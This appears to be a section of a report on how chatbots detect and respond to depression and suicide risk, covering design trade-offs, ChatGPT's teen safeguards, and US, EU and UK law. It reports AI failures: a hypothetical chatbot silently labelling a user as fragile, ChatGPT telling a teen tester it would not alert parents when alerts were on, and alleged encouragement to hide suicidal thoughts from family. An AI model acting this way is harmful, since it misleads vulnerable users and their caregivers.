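### One conversation, two designs

Suppose a man who lost his job in March writes to a general chatbot late at night:

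> "Can you do me a cover letter? I'm useless at interviews now. Barely sleeping, snapping at everyone. They'd have a quieter house without me."

In the first design, a classifier labels him "depressive, high neuroticism" and saves the label in the chatbot's memory without telling him. The chatbot replies warmly and tones down his letter to suit less demanding jobs, but it never asks what he meant by a quieter house. By June he has a new job and is sleeping well. When he asks whether to apply for a promotion, the chatbot still treats him as fragile and suggests waiting.

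In the second design, the chatbot notices the same remarks about sleeping badly and the house being quieter without him. It repeats them to him and asks whether he is having thoughts of killing himself. If he says yes, it pauses work on the letter, asks whether he is in immediate danger, shows a crisis line and helps him contact someone.

Suppose he answers no and says he just thinks he is bad company. The chatbot writes the letter, then offers him the PHQ-9. It explains that this is a screening test for depression, that he can refuse, and that it will not keep his answers. He scores 12, with a 0 for thoughts of death or self-harm. The chatbot shows him how the answers add up and explains that the score is a reason to see a doctor but not a diagnosis. It also offers to help him write down what to say at the appointment. In June, the chatbot's memory contains nothing about his mood.

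The second design is slower, and a man who wanted a cover letter may resent a question about suicide. It also fails if he lies. But it lets him correct its mistakes, which he couldn't do if the system labeled him without telling him.

### Asking first

HopeBot is a good example of how to build the questionnaire. Its final screen lists the score for every question, so users can spot a misunderstanding. According to Guo and colleagues, the system also looks up helplines in British and Chinese directories. This is safer than relying on the model to generate a phone number from its training data.

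HopeBot's users had volunteered for a trial, so the trial's results cannot show how many distressed people would accept a questionnaire in the middle of a conversation. Those who decline may be more unwell than those who accept, so a chatbot should not treat a refusal as a sign that someone is fine.

A clause in the terms of service is not enough for consent. Before an assessment, users need to know what the system will estimate, who will see the result and how long the system will keep it. But a chatbot cannot get permission for every inference. It has to recognise grief to reply kindly to a widow, and it cannot wait for permission to check whether someone is in danger. A workable compromise is to explain at sign-up that the product checks for danger, and to ask separately before scoring anyone's mood or personality.

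The explanation also has to be true. In tests for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, ChatGPT told the user of an account registered to a 16-year-old that it would not contact parents, even though parental alerts were on.

### Saying less than the model could guess

A chatbot can describe what a user said without naming a disorder. The user can easily check a statement like "you've said you barely sleep and keep snapping at people", but "you seem depressed" requires them to accept or reject a conclusion. They are also less likely to mistake a description of their week for a description of their personality.

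The evidence for this safeguard is indirect and comes from research on how people react to labels, such as the study of steelworkers with high blood pressure. Avoiding the word "depression" altogether would make it harder for some people to find treatment. Calmly repeating a delusion could sound like agreement, so the chatbot should describe the person's fear or lack of sleep instead.

The chatbot should sometimes decline to judge whether a user is depressed. Suppose a well-calibrated model divides 1,000 users into 700 with a 2% chance of depression, 200 with 15% and 100 with 50%. If it must answer yes or no and flags only the 100 at highest risk, it wrongly clears 44 people, 30 of them from the middle group. If it instead tells the middle group that it cannot judge and offers them the PHQ-9, it wrongly clears only 14.

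The drawback is that a fifth of users get no immediate answer. The method also works only if the probabilities are accurate. Developers who have not checked calibration could use a cruder rule, such as never judging a trait from a single conversation.

### Checking a flag before acting on it

Offering the PHQ-9 to flagged users, as in the earlier screening example, removes many false alarms but misses more people with depression. The second test also has to add new information, because running the same model again may only repeat its mistake.

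Models do not reliably correct themselves when asked. Rein and colleagues gave models back their own explanations of what their failed crisis replies lacked, and the models then met the missing criterion only 53.2% of the time.

A direct question, a questionnaire or a human reviewer is more likely to catch a mistaken inference. These checks take time, so they suit decisions such as whether to alert a relative. The chatbot can show a crisis line without waiting for them.

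### Handing over to a person

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so its safeguards affect more people than those of any specialist app. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, although the K-Bench results showed that extra reasoning does not always help. An update the month after the announcement led to 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standard, according to the company's own measurements in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

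OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* explains that ChatGPT also shows local helplines through a partnership with ThroughLine, a helpline directory. But users can easily lose track of a helpline mentioned only in the text of a reply. Among the incomplete crisis replies that Rein and colleagues examined, in 21% of the longer conversations the model had offered a route to human help earlier but left it out of the final reply. A panel that stays on the screen would keep the helpline visible even if the model didn't repeat it.

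OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a further, optional step for adults. A user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a brief message that self-harm came up, with none of the chat included.

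This procedure combines consent, a second check and limited disclosure. It is weaker as a way to hand the user over to a person, because the contact may be a frightened friend with no training, and the trained reviewers do not talk to the user. In the Therabot trial, the supervising staff could step in themselves.

Trusted Contact also helps only people who know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reported that the reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned. A colleague who opened a new account was not told about it either, and when she asked, ChatGPT's voice mode first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said that the feature did not yet work in voice mode. It also said that adoption was good, but gave no numbers. NPR checked only a few accounts and did not test whether the alerts work.

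Clinicians who spoke to NPR had mixed views. In focus groups held by psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts said they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may be reluctant to name anyone.

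### What the chatbot remembers

The simplest way to protect users from a stored label is not to store it. A chatbot can keep facts that the user stated, with their dates, and delete those about mood after a few weeks unless the user wants to keep them. If a product keeps inferences, users should be able to see and correct them, though someone who opens their profile may still find the label "probably depressed" there. Wang and colleagues argue that privacy tools should help people understand what a system may infer as well as what they have shared, and Zaman and Hoque want memory to depend on consent. Neither study tested such a tool with users.

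OpenAI keeps its temporary notes about warning signs, called safety summaries, separate from ordinary memory, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the updates that introduced these summaries improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors. OpenAI does not mention any way for users to read or correct them in its announcement.

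Giving users control over memory can also conflict with safety. A Common Sense Media tester, using an account registered to a 13-year-old, described hearing voices, receiving secret messages and going three days without sleep. The tester then claimed to be joking and told ChatGPT to forget what they had said. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, but still recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media considers this a breach of OpenAI's rule against helping minors hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver. An adult making the same request would have a much stronger claim to deletion.

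### Limits for teenagers

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes default safeguards on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can restrict hours of use and receive safety alerts. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, support separate versions for minors in principle but want evidence that this one works.

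Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and rated the product an unacceptable risk. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in reply to those prompts.

| Topic | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
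| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

Referrals overall fell less than referrals to hotlines. The share of replies that pointed to any hotline, professional or medical resource fell from 77% to 74%, which could easily be chance, and the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the test cannot show that the teen version caused the differences.

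The loss of questions is more worrying. Before the launch, nearly all replies to these prompts contained a question, often about whether the teenager was safe, but only 13% did afterwards. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that the experts thought didn't need one. A chatbot that refers people to crisis resources without asking questions will probably both miss danger and raise false alarms.

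To test the parental alerts, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's. Testers played four teenagers who talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for five minutes to an hour. The new accounts produced no alerts, but two accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four. Two of those alerts came within an hour, one after three hours and one after three days. A test the previous November had found delays of 24 hours or more, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

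Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of what a teenager says. OpenAI replied that alerts work only after the accounts have been linked for about three hours, and that some of the test accounts had not been. That delay cannot explain the lack of alerts on accounts linked for longer. But the system had also had hundreds of chances to detect something on the older accounts, so the test does not establish why they got alerts and the new ones did not.

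More alerts would not always make teenagers safer. In one of the four roles, the tester posed as a 14-year-old with an abusive father and wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Adults can choose their trusted contact, but a teenager's alert goes to the linked parent. Letting teenagers also name another adult could make alerts safer in such cases.

These protections also depend on the age estimates that OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an estimate can change, so an account may move from the adult version to the teen version. Adults can correct a mistaken estimate by verifying their age, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this may require an official ID or a selfie video.

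The system can also treat teenagers as adults. In Common Sense Media's tests, accounts registered as adult never switched to the teen version over many days, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The test accounts were too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that plainly stating an age may not be enough to trigger the switch.

Other companies' chatbots have had similar problems with distressed teenagers. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and found that they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but failed systematically with conditions including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. Those tests are a year old, and the companies have since released newer models.

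### Noticing danger without profiling the person

A chatbot that made no inferences about its users would avoid mislabeling them but could miss the only warning someone gives. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after telling the chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. One case cannot show that an alert would have saved her, but it does show why ignoring such messages to protect privacy would be a poor safeguard.

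A chatbot does not need a personality profile to detect danger. It should estimate whether someone is at risk tonight, because it can ask them about it and the answer changes what it should do. A neuroticism score is much less useful, because models usually estimate it poorly from a single conversation, and the chatbot should ask anyone who hints at suicide about it directly, whether or not they are anxious by temperament.

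People may deny being in danger when asked, but a pattern over several weeks could reveal it. This is a good reason to remember specific facts, such as a recent suicide attempt, for a limited time, but a weak reason to store a guess about someone's personality.

Detection may also change what people are willing to say. Some people confide in a chatbot because they think nobody else will read their messages. If they learn that reviewers may read them and alert a relative, they may stop mentioning suicide, and the chatbot will have less chance to help. Keeping the monitoring secret would avoid this, but it would take away their choice. Trusted Contact lets people make that choice before a crisis, but those who never sign up still depend on the chatbot to ask the right question and show them where to find help.

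## What do laws and professional bodies require?

Most of the rules for these chatbots concern what a company claims, how its product responds to talk of suicide, or what it does with personal data. Few restrict inferring someone's mental state, and hardly any require the inference to be accurate.

According to Moen's *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (2026), the United States had no federal statute on AI therapy or companion chatbots as of October 2026, so most rules come from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in 2026. The table shows the main laws in five states.

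| Law and starting date | What it bans or requires | Does it cover inferring a mental state? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, August 2025 | Bans AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Bans it, but only for licensed therapists |
| Nevada, July 2025 | Bans AI built or advertised to provide mental health care | Only as part of diagnosis or other care |
| Utah, May 2025 | Allows mental health chatbots, with limits on advertising and sharing data | Does not restrict it |
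| California, January 2026 | Requires a suicide protocol for companion chatbots | Requires a response to expressed suicidal thoughts |
| California (minors), mostly July 2027 | Limits memory, time spent and attempts to diagnose | Bars diagnosis, but expects companies to judge danger |
| New York, November 2025 | Requires a suicide protocol for AI companions | Requires detection of suicidal thoughts |
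| New York (minors), January 2027 | Bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature | Limits later use of mental health information |

### Laws on AI therapy

Illinois comes closest to banning psychological inference. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". A counsellor who ran a client's session transcripts through a model to look for depression would probably break this rule, even with the client's consent. The rule applies only to licensed professionals, so a technology company could do the same with its users' chats without breaking it. It also seems not to cover psychiatrists, because the Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians.

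Companies still may not offer therapy, which the Act defines as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. The fine can reach $10,000 per violation. Self-help materials are exempt if they do not claim to offer therapy. The Act does not mention screening, so it is unclear whether an app that gives people the PHQ-9 and explains the score would count as diagnosing them.

Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. It also prohibits them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as such care if a person did it. That care includes diagnosis, so an app built to diagnose depression from conversation would be illegal, with a fine of up to $15,000 per violation. A general chatbot that draws the same conclusion is probably legal, because nobody programmed it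 specifically for that purpose.

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the ban could deny people a safe and effective treatment. The Therabot trial partly supports this objection. Nevada's ban has no exception for an app that has done well in a trial, yet residents can still confide in ChatGPT, which has much less evidence as a treatment. But clinicians monitored Therabot's users, and a law that allowed any app to be presented as a therapist would not guarantee such monitoring.

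Utah regulates these products instead. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) applies to a chatbot that holds conversations like those with a therapist, if its supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. The supplier may not sell users' messages or health information, or use their messages to choose advertisements for other products. It must also tell users that the chatbot is AI before they first use it, when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask.

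However, Utah's definition excludes software that only analyses what people write in order to connect them with a human therapist. These limits therefore don't apply to a tool that reads someone's messages, infers that they are depressed and refers them to a clinic, even though its main function is inference. Utah may have wanted to encourage referrals, but the information such a tool produces is as sensitive as that from the tools the definition covers.

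Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont have followed with similar laws, listed in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Tennessee's law, the narrowest of those Moen describes, bans advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, but a company could still offer the same system under another description.

### Laws on companion chatbots

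All 12 companion chatbot laws that Tobey and colleagues compare require companies to have a protocol for inferring from conversation whether a user is having suicidal thoughts or self-harming, and for referring that user to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect when Tobey and colleagues wrote in September 2026, and the other nine start in 2027. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

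These laws can apply to products not sold as companions. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) covers any chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general chatbots. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

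California also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that the law does not define them. From July 2027, companies must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year, a total they could raise by showing everyone a helpline. They do not have to report how many people in danger they missed or how many referrals were false alarms.

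New York's 2025 law on AI companions defines "emotional recognition algorithms" as software that infers emotions from text, audio or video (New York State Senate, *Section 1700 Definitions*, 2025). The law uses the term only to define an AI companion and does not restrict the algorithms themselves. To count as a companion, a system must also remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency, so it is debatable whether it covers ChatGPT.

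For the systems it covers, New York law requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, 2025). The company must also tell users at least every three hours that they are not communicating with a human (Counsel Stack, *New York § 1702*, 2026).

### Stricter rules for minors

California's newer law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it is a regulated medical device designed to do so. Memory of past conversations must be off by default, and only a parent can turn it on. For those aged 16 and 17, a company may store conversations for the teenager to continue later, but it may not use them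 to build "durable profiles". This is one of the few American rules that address the lasting labels a chatbot might create based on a short period of distress.

The law also relies on companies to judge risk. If a company decides that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, mentions only the duty to alert parents. The law bars companies from choosing the alert if it could put the child at risk of serious harm, as it might for a teenager with an abusive father.

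Eichen and Leong explain that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July. As written, the law seems to repeal California's existing rules for minors in January, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, without replacing them until July.

New York's rules for minors are stricter and less flexible. Governor Kathy Hochul signed them in October 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars chatbots from using information about a minor's mental health acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. It also bars them from asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user asked. Each violation can cost a company $25,000.

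These limits would prevent a chatbot from treating a teenager as fragile for months after one sad conversation, but they could also make it harder to recognise a crisis that develops over several days. New York's text has no exception for safety, so OpenAI's temporary notes about warning signs might be illegal there when the user is a minor. California exempts information needed to keep a child safe. A company in New York might also hesitate to let its chatbot ask about suicide when a teenager hints at it while getting help with an essay. The state's attorney general can issue regulations, which could resolve the conflict between these limits and the state's requirement to detect suicidal thoughts.

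### The FDA and the FTC

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Under its general wellness policy, the FDA does not apply these rules to low-risk products whose makers claim only benefits such as better sleep or less stress. A chatbot advertised for "detecting depression" therefore counts as a medical device, while one advertised for "understanding your mood" may not, even if both use the same model. The FDA revised this policy in January 2026, mainly to loosen the rules for wearable devices.

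In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) includes products that increase access to mental health professionals among the devices under discussion, so a tool that Utah exempts could still concern the FDA. However, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, which include the chatbots most people use.

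Members of the FDA's advisory committee saw promise in AI mental health devices but worried about how to monitor suicidal thoughts and about the effects of long-term use, according to ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025). They recommended telling users that they are talking to AI and explaining in the product's labelling what happens in an emergency. The committee only advises the agency. *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices*, an analysis of the meeting by the law firm Sidley, describes the FDA as just beginning to develop its rules for these products.

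The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can act against a chatbot that no medical regulator covers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. The FTC's 2023 case against BetterHelp, an online counselling company, is more relevant to stored inferences. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. The FTC could take similar action against a chatbot company that broke such a promise about inferred depression, but it would be harder to pursue a company that had made no promise.

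### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union also decides whether software is a medical device mainly by its purpose. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction or treatment of disease. An app that promises to screen for depression would normally qualify. Because its results inform decisions about diagnosis, it would usually need approval from an independent body. Software intended for general well-being is not a medical device, so it does not need this approval.

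The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data from the technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. Written messages are not normally biometric data, so the ban probably doesn't cover an employer who analyses them for signs of distress among staff.

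In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission interpreted the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education as covering emotions inferred from how someone types, such as their rhythm, but not from what they write. A voice chatbot would probably count as emotion recognition if it analysed whether a user's voice was shaky, but probably not if it analysed only a transcript. Hesitations recorded in the transcript by speech-recognition software are harder to classify. It is also unclear whether depression, a disorder that lasts for weeks or longer, is an "emotion". The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may interpret the Act differently.

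The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to information that reveals someone's health, and companies usually need explicit consent to use it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice extended the special protection for sensitive data to facts that others can deduce indirectly. The case concerned public officials in Lithuania, whose declarations of interests named their partners and so could reveal their sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the protection applies even if the information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it.

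A chatbot that stores "probably depressed" in a user's profile is very likely handling health data, even if the user is well. It is less clear how the law treats an estimate that exists only while the model writes a reply.

The UK medicines regulator (the MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health tools in February 2025. Under this guidance, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on whether it has a medical purpose and how much its software does, so an app that only displays a leaflet about depression would not qualify. The UK's data protection regulator treats fewer inferences as specially protected data than the EU's court does. Under its guidance, an inference's status depends on how certain it is and whether the organisation drew it deliberately. A vague inference that a model produces by accident might therefore escape special protection in the UK but not in France.

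### Lawsuits over deaths and other harm

Some of the main lawsuits allege that companies detected distress and did too little about it. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to court filings summarised by the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), he repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was going to kill himself. The filings also allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his family and mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. The parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated moderation flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody intervened.

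These are allegations, and OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 reply, arguing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since tests show that a model can recognise a crisis, recommend help and still give a harmful reply. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that month, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm.

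An earlier case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after talking to a companion chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide what the company should have noticed.

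In October 2026, eight states also sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, Levy reports.

A company has a reason not to look for danger if its own flags can help prove that it knew about it. Laws that require detection reduce this incentive but don't remove it, because a company can still choose how sensitive its detector is.

### Professional guidance

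Professional bodies can advise the public and set standards for their members, but they cannot fine a chatbot company. The American Psychological Association's 2025 health advisory warns people not to rely on chatbots in place of a qualified professional. According to *red flags in a mental-health chatbot* (Moen, 2026), the advisory also calls on developers to disclose "clearly and persistently" that users are talking to AI, and to give immediate contact details for services run by people. It notes that "therapist" is an unregulated term in most states, so users can learn very little from the title alone.

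The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large AI models in health care, which covers medicine in general, recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve such models, and that independent auditors check widely used ones after release. It also recommends breaking down results by groups such as age, race and disability, which would help expose the unequal error rates found in screening studies. The American Psychiatric Association offers clinicians a set of questions about an app's privacy, evidence and ease of use. These questions are better suited to choosing an app for a patient than to evaluating a general chatbot the patient already uses.

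### A general chatbot that infers depression without being asked

Suppose a 40-year-old woman uses a general chatbot to tidy her emails. Over three weeks she mentions sleeping badly, cancelling plans and feeling useless, but never suicide. The system infers that she is probably depressed and stores this in its memory. Without ever mentioning depression to her, it starts to suggest less demanding replies to her boss.

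The state laws on AI therapy would probably not apply. Illinois restricts offering therapy, which the company is not doing, and its ban on detecting mental states applies only to licensed professionals. Nevada's law covers systems built or advertised for mental health care, and this one was neither. Utah's limits on selling data and choosing advertisements apply only to systems that a reasonable person would mistake for a therapist, and an email assistant is probably not one.

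California's and New York's companion chatbot laws might cover the chatbot, but their crisis duties concern suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which she has not expressed. Without a medical purpose, the chatbot is also unlikely to be a medical device in the United States, the EU or the UK. The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition do not apply if the chatbot used only her words.

Some privacy laws give users rights over what companies infer about them. California's counts inferences about someone's "psychological trends" as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile, so users can ask for a copy. Washington State's 2023 health privacy law covers health information that a company infers from other data. The GDPR goes furthest because it requires personal data to be accurate and gives users the right to correct them. But users would have to suspect that a company had made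 an inference about them before they thought to ask for it.

Other rules would apply if the case were slightly different. If she were 15, New York's new law would bar the chatbot from using information about her mental health from earlier sessions, and California's would require the chatbot's memory to be off by default. If the company advertised the chatbot as able to detect depression, it would risk breaking Nevada's law and probably need to deal with medical device regulators.

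None of the state chatbot laws in the table would require the company to tell her about the inference or check whether it was right. The company would have the same duties towards her under those laws whether it had validated its model against clinical interviews or never tested it.
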